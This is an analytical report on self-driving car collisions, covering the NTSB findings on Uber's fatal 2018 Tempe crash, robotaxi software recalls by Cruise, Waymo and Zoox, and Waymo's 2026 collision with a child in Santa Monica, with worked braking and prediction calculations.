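Accounts differ on why the system misclassified the woman. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* states that the system could not classify anything as a pedestrian unless it was near a crosswalk. One passage in the NTSB's final report supports this, as does the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a document from the investigation's public files. But the final report's analysis describes a system that could identify pedestrians away from crosswalks and only failed to assign them the goal of crossing. That version fits the software's rules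 better, since a rule for pedestrians away from crosswalks would be pointless if the software could not recognise any there. If it is right, the wrong label and the missing goal were separate faults. A person and a bicycle side by side may also have been hard to classify.

Crossing between intersections was illegal there, and signs on the median told people to use the crosswalk, 380 feet (116 m) away. The median also had brick paving that looked like a footpath and led towards where Herzberg crossed. The city replaced the paving with rocks after her death.

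Herzberg's crossing was an edge case for Uber's software, but Uber knew that people crossed roads away from crosswalks. Its cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and its operators told investigators that they routinely met such pedestrians. Their training included motorised dummies that crossed in front of the car. The NTSB concluded that Uber should have anticipated the risk.

### One second without braking

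The system treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision required a deceleration of more than 7 m/s², or required deceleration to increase by more than 5 m/s² per second. It then withheld braking for one second while the software checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path. The operator could take over during that second, but the system did not alert them when it began. Uber told the NTSB that it added the delay because it was worried about false alarms, which could have made the car brake or swerve violently for no reason.

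If the danger remained, the car braked up to its limits only when this would prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alarm and slowed gently, even if braking hard would have made the impact less severe.

These rules worked badly together. At 43 mph, a car covers 19 m in one second. If it already needs to brake harder than its limits allow at the start of that second, it will need to brake even harder at the end, unless the hazard has moved away or was never there. So if a person stays in the car's path, the delay makes it likely that the car will only slow gently.

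Besides the delay, the limit on how quickly braking could increase was a problem in Tempe. The car was about 22 m from Herzberg when the one-second delay began, and at the limit of 5 m/s³ it would have needed 1.4 s to reach a deceleration of 7 m/s². Even if it had started braking at once, it would have hit her at roughly 31 to 35 mph, depending on how hard it was already slowing for its turn. With the limit of 20 m/s³ that Uber adopted later, it would have hit her at about 23 mph, with about a third of the kinetic energy it had at 39 mph.

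The Volvo also had its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, but these switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no rule for conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk. Its system would have started braking 1.4 s before the impact, barely earlier than Uber's system recognised the emergency. In 17 variations the car slowed enough for her to walk clear. In the other three it hit her at less than 10 mph.

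Volvo assumed in its simulation that the sensors worked ideally. But Thatcham Research, a British organisation, tested the same car model on a closed course, with a dummy pushing a bicycle across the road. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

The NTSB accepted that a short delay may be reasonable in a system that still produces many false alarms. But it objected to combining the delay with a design that did not brake hard when a collision was unavoidable, and with switching off Volvo's system.

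### The operator and the company

According to the NTSB, the probable cause of the collision was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automated driving system because she was distracted throughout the trip by her phone, which was streaming a television show. She looked down for 34 percent of the time the car was moving, and for five of the last six seconds before the collision. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet, but the tablet's data did not support this.

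Street lamps lit the road well enough for a driver to notice Herzberg. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to detect her and start reacting in time to prevent the collision.

Uber had made such a lapse more likely. People tend to supervise a system poorly when it rarely fails, which researchers call automation complacency. This operator had completed the route 73 times with the ADS driving. Each car had carried two employees until autumn 2017, when Uber removed the second to run more cars. Cruise, another developer, used two per car (Fortune, 2019).

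Uber knew before the collision that some operators had broken the rule against using phones. Its cars had cameras facing the operator, and although supervisors rarely reviewed the recordings, they identified 18 operators who had broken the rule between April 2017 and February 2018. Uber dismissed nine and retrained nine. The NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report* adds that Uber's self-driving unit had a technical safety team but no separate division for operational safety and no formal safety plan.

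The NTSB found that Uber contributed to the crash through inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of its operators and a lack of measures against their complacency. It attributed all three failings to an inadequate safety culture. It also listed as contributing factors Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing and the fact that Herzberg was impaired and crossed away from a crosswalk. Tests had found methamphetamine in her blood.

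The website Visual Expert criticises the board for leaving the driving software off that list. The criticism is partly fair, but the NTSB's separate findings say that Uber failed to manage the risk created by the system's inability to classify Herzberg and predict her path. Robert Sumwalt, the board's chairman, called the actions of both the automated driving system and the operator symptoms of the weak safety culture, according to IndustryWeek's *Uber Self-Driving Car Unit’s Safety Culture Slammed by NTSB* (2019).

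The board reasoned that experimental software will fail, so the company testing it needs other safeguards. That makes sense for a test car with somebody behind the wheel. In a robotaxi without a driver, the same forecasting error would be much closer to being the main cause of a crash.

Prosecutors did not charge Uber, Streetsblog (2019) reports. The company reportedly settled with Herzberg's family, according to FreightWaves' *Uber’s “inadequate safety culture” contributed to fatal crash*.

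### What Uber changed

Uber stopped its road tests the day after the collision and closed its Tempe site that May. It resumed testing in December 2018 on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph and with two employees in each car. A new camera system sounded a chime when the person in the driver's seat looked away from the road for several seconds. Uber had also changed how the car predicted movement and braked:

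| | At the time of the collision | From December 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Object changes class | Software ignores its earlier positions | Software keeps using them |
| Pedestrian away from a crosswalk | No goal of crossing | Crossing is a possible goal |
| Emergency | Car waits one second | Car can brake at once |
| Unavoidable collision | Car slows gently | Car brakes hard to reduce the impact |
| Fastest build-up of braking | 5 m/s³ | 20 m/s³ |
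| Volvo's emergency braking | Off | On |

Uber told the NTSB that false alarms had not increased after it removed the one-second delay, but this applies only to speeds of up to 25 mph. The braking distance at 25 mph is less than a third of that at 45 mph, so the software can take more sensor readings before it has to brake hard.

Laing reports that in August 2020 Uber promised to publish more safety information about its self-driving cars. That December, Uber agreed to sell its self-driving unit to Aurora, another developer of automated driving systems.

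### Would the new software have prevented the collision?

Uber also re-ran the collision in simulation with software from September 2018. According to the company, the new software classified Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 s before the original impact, when the car was 88 m away. It predicted that she would cross into the car's path and began to brake more than 4 s before the impact.

The braking part of this claim is easy to check. Four seconds before the impact, the car was about 76 m from her and travelling at 20 m/s. To stop within that distance, it needed a steady deceleration of

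20² / (2 × 76) = 2.6 m/s²

which is well below the system's limit. If the new software classified her correctly and predicted her path that early, it would have prevented the collision.

It is harder to judge whether it would have done so with the real sensor data. The NTSB's earlier document describes a simulation of the sensor data from the crash, but the final report describes a simulation of the circumstances, including the surroundings and Herzberg's known positions. A pedestrian in a reconstructed scene might be easier to recognise than in the recorded data, which would contain the same imperfect returns that the old software had misclassified.

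Once the simulated car brakes, it is no longer where the real car was, so the recorded data no longer matches what its sensors would detect. This hardly affects Uber's result, because the classification and the forecast came before the braking.

A larger weakness is that Uber tested only one case, and its engineers already knew what had gone wrong in it. Passing that test does not show how the software would classify someone pushing a shopping trolley or a wheelchair. The new version also contained other changes, so the re-run could not isolate the effect of keeping the earlier positions. Volvo's simulation covered more ways of walking across the road, but it assumed ideal sensors and so left out the classification problem that had caused errors in Uber's system.

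Uber's result is therefore reasonable evidence that the new software could handle this particular crossing, if the re-run used the recorded sensor data. To learn more, Uber could have restored the old rules one at a time and repeated the run. It could also have replayed ordinary recordings from 45 mph roads and counted how often the new software braked for people who stayed on the kerb.

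## Vehicles that moved in unexpected ways: four robotaxi recalls

Unlike Uber's test car, which never settled on a classification for Elaine Herzberg, a robotaxi can recognize a car or a bus and still predict its path wrongly because the vehicle moves in an unusual way. Between 2022 and 2025, Cruise, which belonged to General Motors, filed two recall reports after collisions involving such errors, and Waymo and Zoox filed one each. In a recall report, or Part 573 report, a manufacturer describes a safety defect and its remedy to NHTSA.

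### Cruise, June 2022: a car leaves the right-turn lane

On June 3, 2022, a driverless Cruise car in San Francisco began a left turn across oncoming traffic. Another car was approaching at about 40 mph in a lane reserved for buses and right turns, where the limit was 25 mph. According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22E-072* (2022), the software predicted that this car would turn right, into the path of the Cruise car. The Cruise car braked hard to avoid a front-end collision and stopped in the intersection. The other car then left the turn lane, drove straight and hit the Cruise car's right rear side.

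Shepardson (2022) reports that the crash injured two people. CNN's *Cruise recalls its robotaxis after passenger injured in crash* (2022) mentions "major" damage and minor injuries to passengers.

The software assumed that a car follows its lane. That is usually a good assumption, but the other car's speed was evidence against it. On a corner with a radius of 10 m, tyres that can provide a sideways acceleration of 8 m/s² allow a speed of at most

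√(8 × 10) = 8.9 m/s

or 20 mph. To slow from 40 to 20 mph at 8 m/s², a car needs 15 m. If the other car was still doing 40 mph when it was closer to the corner than that, it could not have made the turn. Cruise did not give the distance, so the driver may still have had room to brake.

The two pieces of evidence can be combined. Suppose that 98 percent of cars in such a lane turn right and 2 percent drive straight on. Suppose also that one in a thousand of the cars that turn is going this fast so near the corner, but one in five of those that drive on illegally. The probability that a fast car will drive straight on is then

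(0.02 × 0.2) / (0.02 × 0.2 + 0.98 × 0.001) = 80%

These numbers are invented, but they show how a forecast based on lanes can be wrong about the one car that matters even when it is right about nearly all the others.

Cruise says the software chose between two risks, and braked because that was less likely to cause a serious collision. The police reasonably held the other driver mostly at fault, since the driver was speeding and went straight from a turn lane. But the software's choice depended on its forecast. The other car hit the rear of the Cruise car, so the Cruise car might have avoided the collision if it had moved a few metres further.

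Cruise counted one such collision in more than 123,560 driverless left turns across traffic. With only one event, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true rate runs from about one in 5 million turns to one in 22,000. Very few of the turns can have involved a speeding car in the turn lane, so the risk in that situation was much higher than the average across all the turns.

After the crash, Cruise stopped its cars from making these turns and reduced the area they served. On July 6 it installed new software in all 80 affected vehicles, then gradually allowed the turns again. Cruise determined that, with the new software, the car would have taken a different path and avoided the collision.

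### Cruise, March 2023: the hidden front of a bus

On March 23, 2023, an articulated bus, which has two sections linked by a joint, pulled out of a stop in San Francisco in front of a driverless Cruise car. According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023), the car's software first detected both sections, but as the bus moved into the lane, the rear section completely hid the front one. The bus then slowed, but the software predicted that the hidden front section would keep moving and the rear would follow it, so the car braked too late and ran into the back of the bus.

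Nobody was hurt. Autoblog (2023) describes moderate damage to the front of the car, while Cruise's founder, Kyle Vogt, called the collision minor in a post that CDLLife quotes.

Software that treats a bus as one rigid body makes errors when an articulated bus bends. Cruise's software did better by treating the two sections separately, but it then relied on the front section, which its sensors could no longer detect. The sections are joined, so on a straight road they travel at the same speed, and if the rear is slowing, the front must be too.

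Suppose that the bus was travelling at 8 m/s when its front disappeared from view and has been braking at 2 m/s² for two seconds. The sensors measure the rear section at 4 m/s, give or take 0.3. The last measurement of the front was 8 m/s, but two seconds later that figure might be out by 4 m/s. A tracker can weight each value by one over the square of its uncertainty:

speed = (8/4² + 4/0.3²) / (1/4² + 1/0.3²) = 4.0 m/s

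If the tracker instead treated the old measurement of the front and the new measurement of the rear as equally certain, it would calculate 6 m/s. If it used only the front, it would still predict 8 m/s, as if the bus had not braked. Cruise has not published how its software combined the two measurements, but its description is closest to using only the front.

A brief error would probably not have caused the collision. If the Cruise car was following 10 m behind the bus at 8 m/s, it could have waited about 2.5 s after the bus began to brake at 2 m/s², then braked at 6 m/s² and stopped just short of it. Cruise gives neither speeds nor distances, so the actual gap may have been smaller.

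Cruise calls the circumstances rare without estimating how rare. The software had to detect both sections of the bus, the rear section had to hide the front, and the bus had to slow close to the car within a few seconds. None of these is unusual near a bus stop. Cruise had also introduced the fault only ten weeks earlier, in a software release on January 12. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) states that the fault caused no other collisions. The company updated all 300 affected vehicles within two days.

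### Waymo, December 2023: a pickup that faced one way and moved another

On December 11, 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was driving straight along a center turn lane. It was towing a pickup truck backwards and at an angle, so part of the pickup stuck out into the travel lane on the right. A Waymo car came up from behind in that lane and hit the pickup with its front left side. The tow truck kept going, and several minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup.

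Both collisions happened at low relative speeds, according to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024). Neither car had passengers, nobody was hurt, and the damage was minor. Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024) attributes the collisions to a "persistent orientation mismatch" between the tow truck and the pickup, which led the company's software to mispredict the pickup's motion.

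The assumption here was that a vehicle travels in the direction it faces. An ordinary car does this, except when reversing, because its back wheels point along its body. For the same reason, a trailer normally swings into line behind the vehicle towing it. But the rearmost wheels of this pickup were at a large steering angle. They were presumably its front wheels, since it faced backwards.

If those wheels are turned by 20 degrees, the pickup settles with its body 20 degrees off the direction of travel, because only then do the wheels roll straight ahead. With the wheels 4 m behind the hitch, they run

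4 × sin(20°) = 1.4 m

to one side of it, for as long as the tow truck keeps going straight.

The pickup's hitched end was on the left, behind the tow truck, and its far end was on the right, so a line forwards along its body pointed left, out of the Waymo car's lane. The table compares a forecast along that line with the pickup's actual movement, assuming that it travels at 10 m/s and sticks out 1 m into the lane.

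| Angle of the body | Predicted shift to the left after 1 s | Real shift | Predicted time until the lane is clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10° | 1.7 m | 0 m | 0.6 s |
| 20° | 3.4 m | 0 m | 0.3 s |
| 30° | 5.0 m | 0 m | 0.2 s |

Each new forecast would make the same error, placing the pickup outside the lane within a fraction of a second. More sensor readings would not help, because the measured heading was correct. Waymo has not published the forecast, so its direction is an inference. If the forecast had followed the direction the pickup's front end was pointing, it would have shown the pickup moving back towards the Waymo car, which should have made the car brake.

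A constant-velocity forecast would have worked here if it had used the pickup's direction of travel instead of its heading. But engineers cannot ignore the heading, because a turning car's heading changes before the car has moved far to the side. They can instead compare the two directions, which differ by only a few degrees when a car is driving normally. A difference of 20 degrees that lasts more than a second suggests that something else is pulling or pushing the vehicle.

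Waymo calls such a combination of vehicles "exceptionally rare" but gives no figure. By February 2024, its cars had driven more than 10 million miles without a human driver, and the company had reported only this one tow truck. The risk also depends on how often an encounter leads to a collision, and two Waymo cars with the same fault are known to have hit this one pickup. Two human drivers might also have misjudged the pickup, but their mistakes would have been independent.

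Waymo recalled the software in 444 vehicles and updated them between December 20 and January 12.

### Zoox, April 2025: a car that stopped

On April 8, 2025, an empty Zoox robotaxi in Las Vegas hit a passenger car that had approached its lane from the side. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025) attributes the collision to an "inaccurately confident prediction" that the car would enter the robotaxi's lane. The car stopped instead. In a statement reported by Quartz, Zoox said the robotaxi had slowed, steered right and braked hard. The other car had stayed in the shoulder lane. Nobody was hurt, and both vehicles had minor damage.

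Here the software predicted that an approaching car would keep moving. Zoox's public statement describes the car as "quickly approaching", but its recall report describes a vehicle that creeps forward out of a driveway and then stops. Both could be true if the driver came quickly down the driveway and then edged forward. The speed matters because a car braking at 4 m/s² needs about 3 m to stop from 5 m/s, but only 13 cm from 1 m/s. A creeping car can stop almost anywhere, so its movement is poor evidence that it will enter the lane.

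Steering right took the robotaxi towards the side where the car was. This makes sense if the car was about to drive on, since the space behind it would soon have been free. In simplified form, the robotaxi had three options:

| Robotaxi | If the car drives on | If the car stops |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps its lane and speed | Collision | Passes in front of it |
| Steers right | Passes behind it | Collision |
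| Brakes early in its lane | Stops in time | Passes slowly or stops |

Steering right would fail once in a hundred times if the car had a 1 percent chance of stopping, but nearly once in three if the true chance was 30 percent. The software may therefore have forecast the correct path but given it too low a probability. Braking early avoids a collision in both cases and takes a few extra seconds.

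Zoox found in simulation that the fault occurred only above 40 mph. Stopping distances help explain this. With a delay of 0.5 s and braking at 6 m/s², a car needs 22 m to stop from 30 mph and 36 m from 40 mph. A faster robotaxi therefore has to decide earlier, when it is harder to tell what the other driver will do.

The company stopped all its driverless cars after the collision. Two days later it let them return to areas with a top speed below 40 mph but kept them off faster roads in Las Vegas. It identified the cause on April 11 and had updated all 270 affected vehicles by April 17.

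### What a recall establishes

In these four recalls, the companies owned every vehicle, so no private owners had to bring cars to a workshop. The companies had finished updating the software before they filed the reports. Times in the table start from the date of the collision.

| Collision | Vehicles recalled | All vehicles updated | Recall report filed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise, left turn | 80 | After 33 days | After 87 days |
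| Cruise, bus | 300 | After 2 days | After 11 days |
| Waymo, towed pickup | 444 | After 32 days | After 67 days |
| Zoox, driveway | 270 | After 9 days | After 23 days |

The number of vehicles recalled depends on how many cars ran the software, not on how dangerous the fault was. The smallest of these recalls followed the only one of the four collisions that injured anyone.

CNN describes the left-turn recall as the first by a robotaxi operator. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2022) says that NHTSA proposed the recall as the appropriate way to inform the public, and that Cruise agreed "in deference to the agency's position". All three companies called their recalls voluntary. But Waymo's recall report also says that Waymo filed it because it was legally required to notify NHTSA, so "voluntary" does not imply that the company was free to stay silent.

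A recall does not assign blame for the crash. Cruise filed one even though the police mostly blamed the other driver. A recall also does not prove that the remedy works, because the evidence comes from the company. The four reports describe the updates in a few sentences, without giving test results or explaining what changed in the prediction software. They also do not mention side effects, such as whether the new Zoox software brakes more often for cars that were going to wait anyway.

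The temporary restrictions are easier to judge, because a Cruise car that makes no left turns across traffic cannot repeat the June 2022 collision, whatever caused it. Such limits make the service worse, so they suit a fault with a clear trigger, such as a type of turn or a speed. Waymo could hardly have avoided every street where a tow truck might appear, and it did not interrupt its service.

A company can also file a recall before it has a complete fix. In May 2026, Waymo reported that its cars might slow but not stop for flooded lanes on faster roads. At that point the cars had received only an interim remedy, according to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026).

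### Does a patch cover similar situations?

After the Phoenix collisions, Waymo's engineers could have chosen a narrow or a broad fix. A narrow patch would handle pickups towed backwards at an angle. A broader one would handle any vehicle whose heading differs from its direction of travel, including a car sliding on ice. A still broader one would cover anything on tow. Each would have prevented the two known collisions, so it is impossible to tell from them which one Waymo chose.

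There is some evidence that Waymo's cars still had trouble with towed objects. On May 13, 2024, four months after Waymo had finished the update, somebody in Phoenix filmed a Waymo car repeatedly leaving its lane while following a towed tree. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE24016-1* (2024) includes the video in a list of incidents. The cause may have been quite different from the one the update addressed, since a tree has no heading to mislead the software, but a tree is also an object that normally stands still. In a second letter, *Information Request ID PE24016-2* (2024), NHTSA asked how Waymo's system handles normally stationary objects that it detects as moving, such as objects in a trailer.

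Cruise's left-turn patch may similarly have worked perfectly in left turns without reducing other risks from hard braking. In the left-turn crash, hard braking left the car in another vehicle's way. In December 2022, five months after the update, NHTSA opened an investigation into hard braking by Cruise cars, which could cause a vehicle close behind to hit them. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-067* mentions this investigation in the history of a later recall for unexpected braking.

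Updates can also create problems, as Cruise's January 2023 release did with buses. Even a sensible rule can conflict with another. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes cars that stopped for a school bus and then drove on while its stop signals were still active. The software had determined that the waiting car might be in the bus's way, and a rule against obstructing buses made the car move. A company therefore has to test an update on ordinary traffic as well as on the collision that prompted it.

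When the trigger is rare, a lack of repeat collisions is weak evidence that a patch worked. If cars meet a pickup being towed at an angle once in 10 million miles, a fleet could drive several million miles after an ineffective patch without a collision. Searching the recordings for near misses would provide more evidence. In 2025, when Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, NHTSA inferred from one known incident with a school bus that similar ones had very likely happened before.

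### NHTSA's investigation of Waymo

On the day of the towed-tree video, NHTSA opened an investigation, PE24016, into unexpected behaviour by Waymo's cars. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2024) lists 22 initial incidents, 17 of them crashes, and a fleet of 444 vehicles. None of the incidents had caused a known injury. The cars had hit gates, chains and parked vehicles, driven in opposing lanes or entered construction zones. The investigation thus focused on stationary objects and traffic controls and did not cover the Phoenix pickup.

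Ten days later, NHTSA added nine more incidents, including the towed tree and a collision with a utility pole. The agency said that several of the crashes involved clearly visible objects that a competent driver would be expected to avoid. Most of these objects were stationary, so difficulty predicting other road users' intentions does not explain why the cars hit them.

NHTSA demanded videos showing the car's planned path alongside the predicted paths of other road users. Such videos would contain many of the answers missing from the recall reports. The agency allowed Waymo to request confidential treatment for them.

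The investigation ended in July 2025, after 14 months, without further action. By then NHTSA had counted 367 incidents, including 109 crashes and one injury (Asianet Newsable, 2025). NHTSA had asked Waymo for all similar incidents since July 2021, and the fleet had grown to more than 1,500 vehicles, so the rise from 22 incidents does not mean that the cars had become worse.

Shepardson (2025), in *US closes probe into Waymo self-driving collisions, unexpected behavior*, writes that the agency cited its data analysis and two recalls when it closed the probe. Waymo filed one in 2024 after the collision with the utility pole, and the other in May 2025 for collisions with chains, gates and similar barriers.

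The barrier recall covered 1,212 vehicles and a much wider class of situations than the towed-pickup recall. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) lists 7 collisions that NHTSA had cited and 9 more that Waymo reported, between December 2022 and December 2024. Waymo claims only that the new software "significantly reduced the likelihood" of such collisions. This claim is more modest than Cruise's statements that its collisions would not recur, and more believable because barriers come in many shapes. The last of the 16 collisions happened on December 11, 2024, while Waymo was still installing the update, and the report does not specify which version that car had.

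When NHTSA closed its investigation, it saw no need for further action on the incidents it had examined, but it did not find that the cars could now handle every situation of those kinds. In July 2026, a year later, Waymo filed another recall because its cars might enter freeway construction zones and drive through them at speed. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), this could happen because the car fails to recognise the construction zone or gives too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway.

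## People who appeared suddenly in front of or beside the car: four collisions

The Cruise car that ran into the bus and the Waymo cars that hit the towed pickup detected those vehicles but mispredicted their movement. A robotaxi faces a different problem when a truck or a parked car hides someone until the last second, or when a person falls so close to the car that its sensors lose track of them.

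### A cyclist behind a truck

In February 2024, a Waymo robotaxi hit a cyclist at an intersection in San Francisco. In a statement quoted by road.cc, Waymo said that a truck had hidden the cyclist, who followed closely behind it and crossed into the robotaxi's path. The robotaxi braked heavily when the cyclist became "fully visible", but too late. The cyclist's injuries were not life-threatening.

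The words "fully visible" leave open whether the sensors had already detected part of the cyclist, such as a wheel or a helmet at the truck's rear corner. If so, the robotaxi could have braked sooner. Otherwise, it could only have allowed for the possibility that someone was there.

Suppose the cyclist rode 3 m behind the truck at 5 m/s. The front wheel would reach the crossing point of the two paths 0.6 s after the back of the truck had left it. A robotaxi that drove on as soon as the truck was out of the way would have almost no time to respond, since a 0.5 s delay would use up nearly all of the 0.6 s. If it waited one more second, the cyclist would already be in full view.

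Nyberg, Gautier and Tumova (2026), in *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst*, describe two similar collisions. In October 2023, a Waymo car in San Francisco collided with a passenger car that a city bus had hidden. In April 2024 in Phoenix, an SUV stopped in the next lane hid a car turning left across a Waymo's path. Nyberg and colleagues note that the human road users did not avoid these collisions either.

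### Predicting road users the sensors cannot detect

A trajectory predictor normally starts from a detected object, so it makes no forecast for an empty-looking gap between two cars. Occlusion-aware software adds hypothetical road users in the places the sensors cannot reach:

1. It works out which parts of the street are hidden, such as the area behind a truck.
2. It assumes that a road user could be anywhere in that area, moving at any speed up to a chosen limit.
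3. It calculates everywhere that road user could get to over the next few seconds. Engineers call this the reachable set.
4. The planner chooses a speed at which the car can still stop before it meets any part of that set.
5. After each new scan, the software removes the places that have turned out to be empty.

*Occlusion-Aware Contingency Safety-Critical Planning for Autonomous Driving* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses "phantom vehicles" in this way to set speed limits for the car. The planner works out two paths together, one that makes progress and a fallback in case somebody appears. The team tested it in simulation and at real intersections with blocked views.

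Nyberg and colleagues also draw conclusions from what has not appeared. If a car hidden behind the truck would have had to emerge by now and none has, the software can rule that car out and the robotaxi can speed up a little. Their planner combines a forecast in which nobody comes out with one that includes everyone who could.

The method guarantees that the car avoids a collision, provided that its sensors detect everything in their line of sight and hidden road users obey the traffic rules. A child who runs out between stopped cars may not obey them. The demonstration was also in simulation.

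A car has to drive more slowly if somebody could emerge a short distance ahead. The table is based on the same delay of 0.5 s and braking at 6 m/s² as in the earlier examples, and on a person who stops in the car's path.

| Distance at which the person emerges | Highest speed that allows a stop |
|---|---|
| 2 m | 6 mph |
| 5 m | 12 mph |
| 10 m | 19 mph |
| 20 m | 29 mph |

Almost any gap between parked cars could hide a child 2 m ahead, so a robotaxi that had to guarantee it could stop in time would have to drive at 6 mph on most city streets. In practice, its speed has to depend on the probability that someone is hidden, which is much higher beside a school in the morning than on the same street at night.

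### The nine-year-old in Santa Monica

At about 8:30 a.m. on January 23, 2026, an empty Waymo robotaxi hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The most detailed public account is the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary report from March 3 that draws on video from the robotaxi and a school camera.

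The robotaxi had just dropped off a passenger in front of the school and turned left onto 24th Street. In the opposite lane, five vehicles were queuing at a stop sign. The girl got out of the fifth vehicle through its right rear door, went around its front and crossed quickly between it and the Chevrolet Suburban ahead. The robotaxi, which was travelling at 17 mph, braked but hit her with its front right corner. She fell, then walked to the kerb with minor injuries.

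The NTSB has not published the speed at contact. According to Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety*, it was under 6 mph, and the car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge from behind the SUV.

Waymo's claim of an immediate reaction is plausible. The girl came from the robotaxi's left and had crossed most of its width before its right corner hit her. If the Suburban was 1 m from the robotaxi's path and she ran at 3 m/s, she was in view for about 0.9 s. Braking from 17 to 6 mph at 7 m/s² takes 0.7 s, which leaves 0.2 s for the software and the brakes to respond. The distance, her speed and the deceleration are assumptions.

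The opening door probably gave the robotaxi no warning, because it was on the far side of the girl's car.

Accounts differ on why the vehicles were there. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), the document that opened the agency's investigation, describes the girl running out from behind a double-parked SUV. The NTSB describes a queue at a stop sign. People often get out of double-parked cars but usually stay inside a car that is waiting to drive on. Even so, children are likely to be near a queue outside a school at drop-off time, and NHTSA also mentions other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby.

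### Would 15 mph have been slow enough?

The earlier formula for braking distance needs one more term here, because the robotaxi was still moving when it hit the girl:

distance = (starting speed² − final speed²) / (2 × deceleration)

In Santa Monica, the difference between the squares of the speeds was 17² − 6² = 253. Stopping from 15 mph requires only 15² = 225, so with the same braking, a robotaxi that began at 15 mph would have stopped before it reached the girl, with about 11 percent of the braking distance to spare. The highest speed from which it could have stopped in time is √253, or 15.9 mph.

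This assumes that the slower robotaxi would have been just as far from the girl when its brakes came on, and that Waymo's figure for the contact speed is right. The result does not depend much on that figure. Even if the true contact speed had been 8 mph, a car starting at 15 mph would have just stopped in time, because 17² − 8² = 15². The slower car would also have had slightly more room, because it would have covered less ground before its brakes acted.

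The collision happened about 40 feet (12 m) past the end of a school zone, where the limit rose from 15 mph to 25 mph. The NTSB has not published the robotaxi's speed in the school zone. It could have left the zone at 15 mph and reached 17 mph with gentle acceleration, so it may have obeyed both limits. If it had stayed at 15 mph for another 40 feet, it would probably not have hit her.

### Waymo's model of an attentive human driver

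Waymo claims that a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit the girl at about 14 mph. A car has more than five times as much kinetic energy at 14 mph as at 6 mph.

The company attributes the figure to "our peer-reviewed model" without naming it. Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who works on the safety of self-driving cars, compares the claim to Waymo's NIEON model. NIEON stands for a non-impaired driver with eyes on the conflict. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes how Waymo uses the model as a standard for its own software.

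The modelled driver is sober and already looking at the danger when it arises. Waymo takes the driver's response time and evasive manoeuvre from research on human drivers. It then calculates what would happen if the driver only braked, only swerved left or only swerved right, and uses the best of the three results, although a real driver has to choose one without knowing how the others would turn out.

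The model is a demanding standard for reacting to danger. Kusano and colleagues, who all worked for Waymo, write that no human drives at its level, because everybody looks away from the road sometimes. When Waymo placed the model in reconstructions of fatal collisions, as the driver who had to respond to somebody else's surprising action, it reduced the risk of serious injury by 84 percent.

With the 14 mph figure, Waymo is in effect claiming that its robotaxi responded 0.3 s faster than an attentive person, which is believable. Braking distance is proportional to the difference between the squares of the initial and final speeds. From 17 to 14 mph, that difference is 93, or 37 percent of the robotaxi's 253. At 7 m/s², the robotaxi braked over 3.6 m, so a human braking equally hard would have braked over 1.3 m. The human would have driven the other 2.3 m at full speed, which takes 0.3 s.

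It is also hard to verify. Waymo's announcement does not explain when the modelled driver would first have seen the girl, and peer review of a model does not cover every later use of it. Kusano and colleagues acknowledge that some scenarios require expert judgement. Waymo is also involved in newer research on how people avoid collisions. *Active inference as a unified model of collision avoidance behavior* (2025) had seven authors, four of them Waymo employees, and the company paid for part of the university's share of the research.

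### A careful driver might have been slower already

In *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, Koopman objects that the comparison only measures how a driver reacts once the child is visible, whereas a careful driver would already have slowed down because of the school, the children and the stopped cars. He makes the same objection to Zoox's claim that its robotaxi could not have avoided the door of the parked Cadillac.

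The model's purpose supports this objection, because Waymo designed the tests that use it to evaluate urgent responses to surprising actions by other road users. If the modelled human starts at the robotaxi's speed of 17 mph, the comparison cannot show whether that speed was sensible.

The table repeats the calculation for other starting speeds, with the same extra 0.3 s for the human and equally hard braking by both.

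| Speed before braking | Contact speed with the robotaxi's response | Contact speed with the human's response |
|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | 19 mph | 25 mph |
| 17 mph | 6 mph | 14 mph |
| 15 mph | Stops in time | 11 mph |
| 13 mph | Stops in time | 6 mph |
| 11 mph | Stops in time | Stops in time |

A human driver approaching at 13 mph would have hit the girl about as hard as the robotaxi did, despite responding more slowly, and one approaching at 11 mph would not have hit her. Slowing from 17 to 13 mph along 50 m of queuing cars would have delayed the robotaxi by two seconds. Even if a child ran out from only one such queue in ten thousand, slowing at every queue would add up to about five and a half hours of delay for each collision prevented.

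The first row supports Waymo, because a human driver at the legal limit of 25 mph would have hit the girl at almost full speed. In KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*, William Riggs of the University of San Francisco points out that Waymo's cars obey speed limits in school zones, unlike many human drivers, and that a faster car would have done much more harm. The robotaxi was probably safer here than many human drivers would have been, but less safe than a careful driver with equally fast reactions.

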